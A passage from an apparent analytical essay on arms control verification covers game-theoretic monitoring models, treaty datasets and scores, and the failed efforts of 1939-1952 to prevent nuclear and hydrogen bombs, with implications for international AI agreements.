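AI agreements would face the same difficulty. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors who certify the amount of compute in a data centre could also learn what security systems protect it, and that rivals who design verification tools together might insert hidden flaws to fake compliance later. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that an agreement not to develop artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could succeed under a less than ideal trade-off. The last row of the table suggests that a very large S could make such an agreement possible, but only if both governments believed that racing would be that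 damaging.

### Why temptation alone does not prevent a deal

Now suppose inspections revealed nothing except whether B was complying. Coe and Vaynman show that however much B stood to gain by cheating, some level of monitoring short of certainty would then be enough to support a deal. This is surprising, because one would expect a decisive weapon to be the hardest to give up.

With good enough monitoring, B gains no head start by signing. If it cheats, it arms as quickly as it would have without a deal, and A finds out at once and responds as effectively as it would have anyway. A therefore risks nothing by signing, and both states save the cost of arming for as long as the deal lasts. On this account, states fail to agree because monitoring would expose their other secrets, rather than because the weapon is attractive.

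The result depends on each period being short enough that B can make only modest progress before A next receives information. If λ and G are both doubled in the example, B expects to gain 7.4 from a period of cheating and can lose at most 5.9, so even certain detection doesn't deter it. If A then received information twice as often, B would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of success between reports, and certain detection would again deter it. The result does not hold for a weapon that a state could finish between one report and the next.

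Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in the talks over Iraq's weapons, the interwar disarmament conferences and the Cold War. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This share indicates how important the cases are, but it is not an estimate of the spending that better inspections could have prevented.

### Changing the other assumptions

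In the model, A may miss a violation but never sees one that did not happen. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of false alarms would make deals harder to sustain but leave their results qualitatively the same. In the example, if A wrongly concluded that B was cheating in 1 per cent of periods, and each mistake ended the deal for good, B's expected surplus would fall from 6 to about 3, and the detection rate needed would rise from 17 per cent to 45 per cent. Parties that investigate an alarm before acting on it would lose less.

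They also assume that B's success becomes known at once, because B has strong reason to announce it and demand a better share. That is plausible if B wants bargaining power, but less so if it is planning a surprise attack or fears being attacked while its arsenal is small. If B could keep the weapon secret and still collect its reward for compliance, A would need to detect 28 per cent of violations. A might also have to find a finished weapon, which can be easier to hide than the plant that made it.

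Detecting violations deters them only if a response follows. New Paradigms Forum's *Some Thoughts on Modern Arms Control Challenges* argues that there is little point in good verification, or even in a treaty, if a government is unwilling to act on violations. If A acted on only half of the violations it detected, it would need to detect 33 per cent of all violations to deter B as well as before. The American strategist Fred Iklé opposed arms control agreements with authoritarian regimes, arguing that domestic politics would keep American leaders from responding even when verification worked.

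In the model, the number of states that can arm affects how much monitoring an agreement needs. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and monitor each other. The surplus must then outweigh the two states' combined temptations. With the example's numbers for each state and S still at 6, each must detect 44 per cent of the other's violations, up from 17 per cent when only one could arm.

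The proof covers only two states. If the same calculation applied to larger groups, three states would need a detection rate of 72 per cent and four a rate above 99 per cent, while for five no rate would be high enough. But this assumes that the surplus stays the same size as the group grows. If each new party brought another 6 of avoided costs, 17 per cent would be enough for any number of states. The effect of adding a state therefore depends on whether it saves the group as much as it adds in temptation to cheat. A state whose programme would have frightened the others into expensive responses may well save that much, but one that could build the weapon without provoking much reaction may not.

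Larger groups also create problems that the sum leaves out. Inspectors who report to every member pass a state's secrets to more potential enemies. And since punishing a violator burdens the state that does it, each member may wait for another to act.

### Who decides what is adequate

Coe and Vaynman treat the value of the weapon and the cost of conflict as facts that both states know. Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, argues that such judgements rest on political beliefs that technical evidence can't settle.

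She traces the argument through changes in American policy. In the first decade of the Cold War, many officials wanted nearly foolproof verification. In the 1960s, Thomas Schelling, Morton Halperin and others around Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued for "adequate" verification, which would deter militarily significant violations or detect them in time to prevent harm. The Reagan administration demanded a much stricter standard, "effective" verification, because its officials believed even low-level cheating could give the Soviet Union an advantage. Yet Paul Nitze, the administration's arms negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that "effective" meant detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. The two camps could define their standards in almost the same words and still disagree about which violations were significant.

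In the model's terms, they disagreed about G. An official who puts it at 20 will accept a 17 per cent chance of detection, while one who puts it at 40 will insist on 54 per cent, even if both accept the same estimate of what the satellites can detect. Gallagher takes her position largely from Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, who treated the odds of detection as one part of a wider political judgement about whether an agreement served a state's interests. Bull thought those interests, and the importance a state placed on keeping its word, usually affected its compliance more than the risk of being caught did.

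Opponents of an agreement can also try to block it by demanding strict verification. According to Gallagher, some Reagan officials demanded on-site inspections because they were confident Moscow would refuse. The US Senate's 1999 debate on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty focused on technical questions such as the risk of undetected foreign tests, but she attributes much of the opposition to party rivalry and a wish to keep the option of testing. In *New START Ratification*, Kristensen accused a handful of senators of using doubts about verifying a 2010 treaty with Russia to extract billions of dollars for nuclear modernisation.

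Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic politics causes trouble only because the trade-off is usually severe. If inspections exposed few secrets, each side could accept enough of them to satisfy the other's hawks. The test ban is a difficult case for this reply, because better monitoring would not have won over a government that wanted to go on testing. Gallagher's (1990) history, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, ends with the Reagan administration's announcement that a comprehensive ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified.

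The two accounts are partly compatible. The trade-off can explain why governments that want an agreement fail to reach one, and Gallagher explains why some governments don't want one, or set a verification standard that no rival could meet. That standard may also rise with the number of parties. Smith (2020) argues in *Verification After the New START Treaty* that a treaty that added China and covered smaller, more easily hidden weapons would need stricter verification than the existing treaty between the United States and Russia. Closer inspection of those weapons is also likely to expose the most secrets.

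## Comparisons across many treaties and technologies

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal fails when the monitoring it needs would expose too many secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that both the monitoring needed and the secrets exposed depend partly on the technology. Low distinguishability means a deal needs more monitoring, and high integration means that monitoring puts more secrets at risk.

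Drones have both problems, since military and civilian models look much alike and drones have many uses. A ban on armed drones would therefore require inspections of civilian drone factories. Those inspections could reveal trade secrets about batteries and motors, as well as how many military drones of other kinds the country could build in a war. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail when a technology has both problems, and they call this combination a "dead zone". A technology with only one of the problems should be easier to limit. If it is hard to distinguish but has few uses, countries could use intrusive inspections. If it is easy to distinguish but has many uses, they could use satellites and restricted inspections.

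### Twenty-four technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed the weapons and weapon platforms that states have used since the industrial revolution. They drew on histories of military innovation, economists' lists of inventions, American government lists of critical technologies and the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Their list has 24 technologies, five of which changed so much over time that they appear twice, making 29 episodes.

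They rated a technology's distinguishability as high or low based on its physical features, how states develop it, how they deploy it and how fast they could convert it from civilian to military use. They rated a technology's integration based on its range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. When these features supported different ratings, they judged which mattered most.

| Technology | Episodes | Examples | Episodes with some agreed or imposed limit |
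|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 | 2 |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | 16 |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | 3 |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 | 1 |

States limited the technology in some way in all 18 episodes where it was easy to distinguish, but in only 4 of the 11 where it was hard. (In at least three of the 18, the victors of a war imposed the limits on the losers.) This large difference supports the part of the claim about visibility.

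The evidence on integration is weaker. Among the technologies that were hard to distinguish, limits emerged in three of six episodes with few uses and one of five with many uses (the "dead zone"). If the four episodes with limits had been distributed at random among these 11, the dead zone would have contained at most one of them about 35 per cent of the time.

"Some limit" is also a loose measure of success, since a cap on battleship tonnage counts as much as a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The best-known agreements not to develop a weapon cover nuclear, chemical and biological arms. All three technologies are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, so high distinguishability is not essential for such an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe argue that agreement was possible in the nuclear case because the technology was isolated enough from the rest of a country's forces for governments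 to tolerate inspectors.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the only agreement in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because its members had no good way to verify it. But if a failed negotiation and an unverified treaty both support the theory, it is hard to see what would refute it. They say they are predicting the obstacles negotiators face, not just whether a treaty results. That is reasonable, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever interprets the history.

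Their most convincing evidence comes from missiles and spacecraft. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, with inspections of space-launch sites as well as missile bases, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for both. Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles were in silos and space rockets had become larger and visibly different, and Washington stopped asking for inspections. Meanwhile, military and peaceful spacecraft became harder to tell apart, since a vehicle that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In June 1979 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress.

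Both negotiations involved two parties, and relations between them were the same, which makes distinguishability a more plausible explanation for the difference. Another possible explanation is that the United States was about to fly the Space Shuttle, which Moscow wanted to include in the ban, and had its own reasons for refusing to limit it.

The dataset can't test whether the number of actors matters, because Vaynman and Volpe chose not to separate agreements between two states from larger ones. They reasoned that separating them would suggest in advance that the number of actors determines the result.

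AI is not among the 24 technologies. The selection rules exclude components and means of production, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, both of which the appendix rates as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe note that including such items would have overstated the support for their theory, because states had little reason to limit them anyway.

In their conclusion, they predict that AI will fall in the dead zone and that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". Telling a military AI system from a civilian one would require access to its inner workings, and governments would refuse that access because similar algorithms will run in many of their weapons and commercial products. They suggest agreeing on how states may behave instead of what states may possess.

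This extrapolates from the theory and applies most directly to bans on military AI. An agreement that stopped everyone from training models beyond a certain capability would cover civilian and military developers alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. But inspectors would still have to tell forbidden training from permitted computing, and they might learn secrets in the process.

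### Measuring verification on paper

The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden has a larger collection of treaties. Its database, described in the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, covers arms control agreements since 1817 and was first released in 2024. In April 2026, more than 20 teams spent two days online using it to look for lessons for governing AI, according to the centre's *AMC Data*. In its invitation, *Research Sprint* (2026), the centre asked students and researchers for a blog post, policy brief or chart.

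In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups by their oversight. Agreements whose compliance an independent body could check ranked highest, followed by those under which states report on themselves, those that only provide for consultation, and those with no oversight. The last group was the largest, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements.

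Tefera and colleagues call this a fragile political choice. But some of these agreements may have lacked oversight because they didn't need it. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no verification provisions because American officials expected to spot weapons in orbit with their own intelligence. A count of this kind can miss the difference between a treaty on a highly visible technology and a badly designed one. It also gives a minor regional pact as much weight as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

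A second study, *Trust but Quantify* by Miars, Riley and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. Of the score's six components, the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access have the most weight (2 each), followed by whether inspections happen automatically and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover (1.5 each). The independence of the inspectors and any provisions on national technical means count for less because the team regarded them as supporting arrangements rather than direct checks on weapons.

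| Agreement | Signed or agreed | Form | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I (long-range nuclear arms) | 1991 | Bilateral | 58.69 |
| New START (its successor) | 2010 | Bilateral | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | 1987 | Bilateral | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2015 | Multilateral | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 1992 | Multilateral | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Multilateral | 18.82 |
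| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | Multilateral | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 1971 | Multilateral | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones. Miars and colleagues also conclude that multilateral agreements have weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous. They attribute the high scores to "political symmetry", since the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other.

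### Whether more parties cause weaker verification

The scores fit the claim that arms control is harder with more parties, but several other differences could produce the same pattern. The three lowest scores belong to agreements signed by 1972, when even the superpowers did not inspect each other's missile bases. Among the agreements reached since 1987, the three bilateral ones average 56 and the two multilateral ones 43. That gap of about 14 points is much smaller than the 38-point gap between the same bilateral treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention. The team singled out these five agreements for comment, and they are too few to show how much of the gap would remain in a proper comparison.

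The weapons also differ. The bilateral treaties at the top concern missiles, while the Biological Weapons Convention covers microbes that a state can grow in a vaccine plant. By Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning, even two states would have had difficulty verifying compliance with the convention. The Iran deal scored 30 points higher with seven countries involved, although only one had to prove its compliance. A better test would compare agreements on the same weapon, from the same period, with different numbers of states under inspection, but 31 agreements offer few such pairs. All three bilateral treaties are also between the same two states.

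The choice of components also affects the comparison. Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, found that all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means in the database were in bilateral treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment. Giving points for these clauses therefore favours bilateral treaties, even though states can also use satellites to watch the other members of a multilateral treaty. Counting the number of mechanisms may favour treaties that list many narrow types of inspection over a treaty that gives a single inspectorate broad access.

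Giving more weight to independence would help multilateral agreements. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, looked at 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, but in only 53 per cent of the multilateral ones, with international bodies doing the rest. This is partly because mutual inspection among n parties requires n(n − 1) arrangements, which is 2 for a pair, 90 for ten states and more than 35,000 for 190. An international inspectorate needs only one arrangement with each member. According to Leklem and Maheshwari, such bodies also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Adding parties may therefore change the kind of verification as well as its strength.

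Moheb's undergraduate thesis, *21st Century Trust Issues* (2021), examines whether the number of parties to an agreement affects the number of verification methods, using agreements from 1925 to 2010. The overall results were contradictory, but among multilateral agreements, those with more members tended to have more methods. This makes it look unlikely that verification declines steadily with each additional party, but it doesn't refute the finding that bilateral treaties score higher, since a large treaty may have many weak methods.

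The Uppsala teams found patterns in two days but did not have time to settle what they were counting. Chennery and colleagues assign the 99 mechanisms to 31 agreements, while Leklem and Maheshwari assign them to 33. Tefera and colleagues include the American-Soviet SALT talks of the 1970s among the agreements with independent inspection, but the resulting treaties relied on each side's own satellites. These results are useful mainly as starting points for slower research.

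### The agreements that are missing

Even accurate scores for every treaty would leave out the negotiations that failed. Suppose pairs of states conclude six of every ten agreements they attempt and groups of ten conclude only two. If they all insist on the same standard of verification, their treaties will score the same, and the data will show no effect of group size. Large groups may instead save a negotiation by accepting weaker verification, where a pair would have walked away. Their treaties would then score lower even though they had reached agreement. A researcher who sees only signed treaties can't tell how much harder it was for the larger groups to agree.

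Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* reduces the problem by including agreements that states proposed after 1945 but never brought into force. When Budlong (2021) used these data in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, 29 of the 48 agreements had taken effect. Vaynman and Volpe go further by starting with technologies, so they also include weapons that have no treaty. Neither approach includes proposals that officials dropped before making them public.

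### Compliance and success

Strong verification provisions are meant to get states to comply, and compliance is meant to prevent war or the spread of a weapon. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for non-proliferation, American-Russian arms limits and test bans. That is encouraging, though the record would not include undetected violations.

High scores have not kept agreements in force. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, although Budlong says experts agreed that Iran was complying. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. The Biological Weapons Convention scored a third as high as these agreements and is still in force, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while belonging to it.

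In her master's thesis, Budlong found that a lack of verification was one of the conditions associated with longer-lasting agreements. Weak verification need not be the cause, since states may leave out inspections when they have little desire for the weapon anyway. A treaty that never uncovers violations also gives its members fewer reasons to quit. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026) found no significant link between the share of signatories that failed to ratify an agreement and either its number of verification mechanisms or whether it was bilateral.

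Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, measured success more directly, by how long agreements lasted and whether the parties went to war over the issues they covered. He scored 19 agreements, or groups of similar agreements, on how much authority, including to monitor and inspect, they gave to a treaty body or international organisation. These scores accounted for only 12 per cent of the variation in success. The Minsk agreements on Ukraine failed despite one of the highest scores, while the demilitarisation of the Åland Islands in the Baltic has lasted since 1921 with one of the lowest.

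The involvement of third-party states was much more closely related to success. Lippert rated eight of the nine agreements with a third-party state as fully successful, compared with one of the ten without. These states had no forces of their own to limit and served as guarantors or helped carry out the agreement. Adding them creates no new programme to monitor, so they could make an agreement easier to keep. They may also prefer to join agreements that already look likely to hold.

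## Attempts to stop nuclear weapons before they were built

Collections of treaties leave out most failed proposals. Between 1939 and 1952, scientists and officials made three serious attempts to stop nuclear weapons that no country, or only one, had built. Each depended on very few actors, and none worked as intended.

### Withholding the physics of fission

Researchers discovered in December 1938 that a neutron can split a uranium atom, a process called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons to split further atoms, the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, the United States and one or two other countries. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976),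 Weart reconstructs from letters and interviews how Szilard tried to put this idea into practice.

In early 1939 only two groups were doing the difficult experiment that would show whether fission releases neutrons. One worked in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie. The other, at Columbia University in New York, included Szilard and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi. An agreement between them would have had only two parties, but both Fermi and the Paris group believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question. They overestimated the competition because they could read their rivals' papers but couldn't see unpublished experiments.

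Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie on 2 February. In reminiscences published in *The Intellectual Migration*, he said he had proposed that British, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. Weart describes a more tentative letter, in which Szilard wrote that some restriction might be necessary and that he would send a cable if his colleagues agreed on one. Two days later Fermi, who disliked secrecy, wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission work without mentioning any restriction. No cable came, and in March the Paris group published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

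The Columbia physicists had by then found the same thing and, after an argument, asked their journal to delay printing. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would hold them back. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, went along with it despite his doubts. The Paris group was the main one that had not yet agreed.

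Joliot-Curie refused. Weart found several reasons for this, although the official American history of the bomb, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), attributes it to the publication of a single letter. Joliot-Curie believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, especially one that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. He thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and his group might lose funding for it if others published first. The team also expected private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American press release had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the Paris discovery, which suggested that it was no longer secret.

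Violations of this agreement would have been easy to see, since breaking it meant publishing a paper. But a published fact can't be made secret again, so the others would always detect a violation too late. Szilard thought of a way to punish violations. He argued that if Columbia went on withholding its results, its physicists would know the Paris group's findings but the Paris group would not know theirs, and Joliot-Curie would have to agree to withhold his own. Szilard's colleagues weren't convinced, and Columbia published too.

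On 22 April the Paris group reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The result persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

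### How secrecy worked a year later

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American physicists kept publishing, and their government told them to arrange any censorship themselves. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded a few colleagues to hold back their work. He also suggested paying young physicists extra to make up for the recognition they would lose by not publishing.

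In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a description of making neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not seen the work's connection with weapons. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. The committee released harmless papers and showed the others only to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised that authors would eventually receive credit, with the original date. The censorship was complete within weeks. The physicists had imposed it on themselves, just as biologists voluntarily paused certain genetic experiments in 1974.

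Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he needed fewer people's consent. No foreign laboratory had to agree, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office. The war had also changed minds. France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

The most valuable secret may have been that carbon works as a moderator, the material a natural-uranium reactor needs to slow neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson discovered this in 1940, and a Columbia administrator persuaded an angry Fermi not to publish. Later that year German scientists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough.

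Weart says that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, which is probably the most one can claim. A working reactor would have let Germany make plutonium, but Germany would still have had to separate the plutonium and design a bomb during a war it was losing. Secrecy also hid how little the Germans had achieved. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that a false fear of Hitler's progress had spurred President Roosevelt to build the bomb. Breit's censorship helped keep results from Germany but did nothing to restrain the United States, which was about to build the weapon, so it was more like an agreement among suppliers to withhold knowledge than an arms control agreement.

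Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, reportedly said after the war that twelve people could have prevented the bomb by agreeing among themselves in the summer of 1939. His number is roughly in line with Weart's list of the main discoveries between March 1939 and the spring of 1940, which credits 15 people by name, along with unnamed groups in the Soviet Union.

But nobody in 1939 could have drawn up that list, because it includes Louis Turner of Princeton, who worked out in 1940 that a reactor could make bomb material from ordinary uranium, and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who showed in Britain that a country could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. If any of them had kept silent, someone else might have made the same discovery. Heisenberg's date is also too late, because by that summer the Paris results had been published and scientists had alerted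 the British and German governments. His agreement would have had to include Germans, weeks before the war, and none of the others could have checked what the Germans were doing. Szilard, who feared a German bomb more than anything, had left them out of his plan for that reason.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. An agreement would have required it to give them up and every other country, above all the Soviet Union, not to develop them. The United States knew very little about Soviet work, while the Soviet Union had spies in the American programme and could read Smyth's history, which its secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the negotiations in detail.

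The American proposal began as a State Department report in March 1946, written largely by consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts the report's warning that inspection would not be enough if governments went on exploiting atomic energy for themselves. The report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous activity, from mining to the production of bomb material. Any enrichment plant under national control would then have been a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would gain all of them if the system collapsed.

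Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman appointed to present the plan at the United Nations, changed it to leave more mining and refining to private companies. He also called for swift and certain punishment of violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The process would start with a survey of Soviet uranium, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

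Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The commission kept debating details, such as where inspectors could go, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

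Much of the argument at the time was about the veto, which probably mattered least. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could act against it whatever the Security Council decided. The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium deposits. Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. The United States, for its part, would have lost its bombs under Gromyko's plan before it knew whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some.

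Coe and Vaynman's trade-off fits these talks well. For Stalin, the access that would have reassured the Americans could also have helped them destroy his programme. Inspectors looking for uranium plants would have produced a list of targets, and an attack on them was plausible. Several American generals favoured striking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and one military analyst publicly proposed an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attack.

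The American monopoly made a deal less attractive to the United States. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on control of the uranium supply, claiming in December 1945 that the United States and its allies held 97 per cent of world output. He kept the efforts to control uranium secret, which made his estimate hard for other officials to challenge. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came four years and one month after the first American one.

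Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would not have helped. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it. After August 1945 Stalin was committed to getting a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given the bomb up. By mid-1946 Truman's administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Historians know less about Soviet thinking than American, so this judgement is less certain for the Soviet side. But a different American negotiator would still have faced the problems of secrecy and of who would move first, so these explain the failure better than Baruch's vanity or the quarrel about the veto.

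Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that an agreement might have been possible if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces, because each could then have given up the same thing. This qualifies the claim that agreement is easier with fewer developers. In 1946 only one state could make a bomb, which was part of the difficulty. A second nuclear power might have made equal limits easier to negotiate, but by then it would have been too late to agree not to develop the weapon.

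### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, some American scientists pressed for a hydrogen bomb, which would release energy by fusing light atoms such as deuterium. They planned to use an ordinary atomic bomb to reach the hundreds of millions of degrees that fusion requires, but nobody yet knew how to make this work. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that physicists expected the fuel to cost cents per gram, compared with hundreds of dollars for fissile material, and saw no upper limit to the bomb's power.

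There were again two actors, but this time each had some means of watching the other. The Americans had learned of the Soviet test without inspectors in the country, but they had no comparable way to observe Soviet research on the hydrogen bomb.

In October 1949 the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission all hoped that nobody would develop the hydrogen bomb. Most of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi instead proposed that Truman invite other nations to join in "a solemn pledge not to proceed" with development or construction. Fermi reluctantly thought that if the Soviet Union went ahead, the United States would have to do so too. He and Rabi thought other countries could probably detect a test even without inspections.

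The physics supported them, because a hydrogen bomb test would have to be very large, and an explosion that size in the open throws radioactive debris into the atmosphere, where winds carry it across borders. Other countries can collect the debris on aircraft filters and analyse it. The design was also so uncertain that no government could rely on the weapon without testing it. Bundy later argued that the two countries could therefore have banned large thermonuclear explosions and left theoretical research alone. Neither side would have had to admit inspectors, and as long as both complied, neither would have had debris from the other's tests to study.

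Debris from a nuclear test can reveal how the bomb works. According to research published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, British scientists learned the key to hydrogen bomb design from the remains of a Soviet test in 1955. Soviet scientists may have learned it the same way from the first American test, though historians doubt that their equipment was good enough. A test ban would have spared the United States and the Soviet Union this risk.

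Nobody presented Fermi and Rabi's proposal to Truman or asked them to develop it, and very few people knew about the debate. Truman therefore had to choose between building the hydrogen bomb and renouncing it unilaterally. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, saw no reason to think the Soviet Union would follow an American example. At a seven-minute meeting in January 1950, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. His advisers said yes, and he decided to go ahead.

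### The standstill proposal of 1952

Vannevar Bush revived the idea of a test ban before the first American hydrogen explosion. He served on Oppenheimer's panel of disarmament advisers, and the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list both men as present on 6 May. The panel proposed postponing the test and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test a hydrogen bomb. Bush told Acheson that a test on 1 November, three days before a presidential election, would leave the next president with a more dangerous world he had no part in choosing. The panel also argued that a successful test would show Soviet scientists that the weapon was possible.

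Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, objected that the Soviet Union could use the pause to catch up and then test. He also doubted that the United States could always monitor a ban from outside. This concern was reasonable, since underground explosions later became a central problem in the test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963. Senior officials dismissed the proposal in October, and the test went ahead on schedule. Two years later, Oppenheimer's part in urging delay was among the accusations at the hearings that cost him his security clearance.

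Bundy thought the 1952 proposal might have been a great missed opportunity for the United States, and the historian Barton Bernstein has asked whether it was. Bundy had served as the panel's secretary, so he was not a neutral judge, but he had a good argument that the United States could have detected a Soviet violation and survived it. The physicist Herbert York calculated that even if the United States had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, it could still have built its own weapon in time. The United States also had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union.

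The evidence on Soviet intentions is less encouraging, since Bundy himself found no sign that Stalin or his scientists hesitated to pursue a hydrogen bomb. They knew it might be possible from their own work, from the spy Klaus Fuchs and from American public statements. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

This shows that the Soviet Union would build the weapon without an agreement, as one would expect of a government that thought its rival was building it. It does not show that Stalin would have refused a mutual test ban, because nobody proposed one to him. He would likely have refused, given his earlier determination to match the American bomb. But his main objection to the Baruch Plan, foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, would not have applied, and he died in March 1953, four months after the American test. An offer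 would probably have failed in 1949, but it would have had a somewhat better chance after his death if a standstill had still been under discussion. Either way, the United States would have lost little by asking.

### Choosing which step to forbid

In all three cases the number of actors was close to the minimum, so having too many of them doesn't explain the failures. The small numbers would have helped more if the physicists of 1939 had known how few they were, or if the governments of 1946 had started from similar positions.

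The proposals also differed in what a monitor would have had to detect. Fermi and Rabi's pledge covered development, but their evidence of a violation would have come only when another country was ready to test. For years before that, a few theorists with pencils and early computers could have broken the pledge without anyone outside knowing. A ban on testing would have prohibited an act that other countries could detect. But it would also have let both countries continue their research and come closer to a weapon, leaving less time between a decision to break the ban and a first explosion.

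An agreement not to test made sense for the hydrogen bomb because its designers needed a test to develop it. It would not have stopped a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima, whose design was never tested before use. To prevent a bomb of that kind, monitors would have had to find the plant that enriched the uranium, and the Soviet Union would not let inspectors look for one.

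## What the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit

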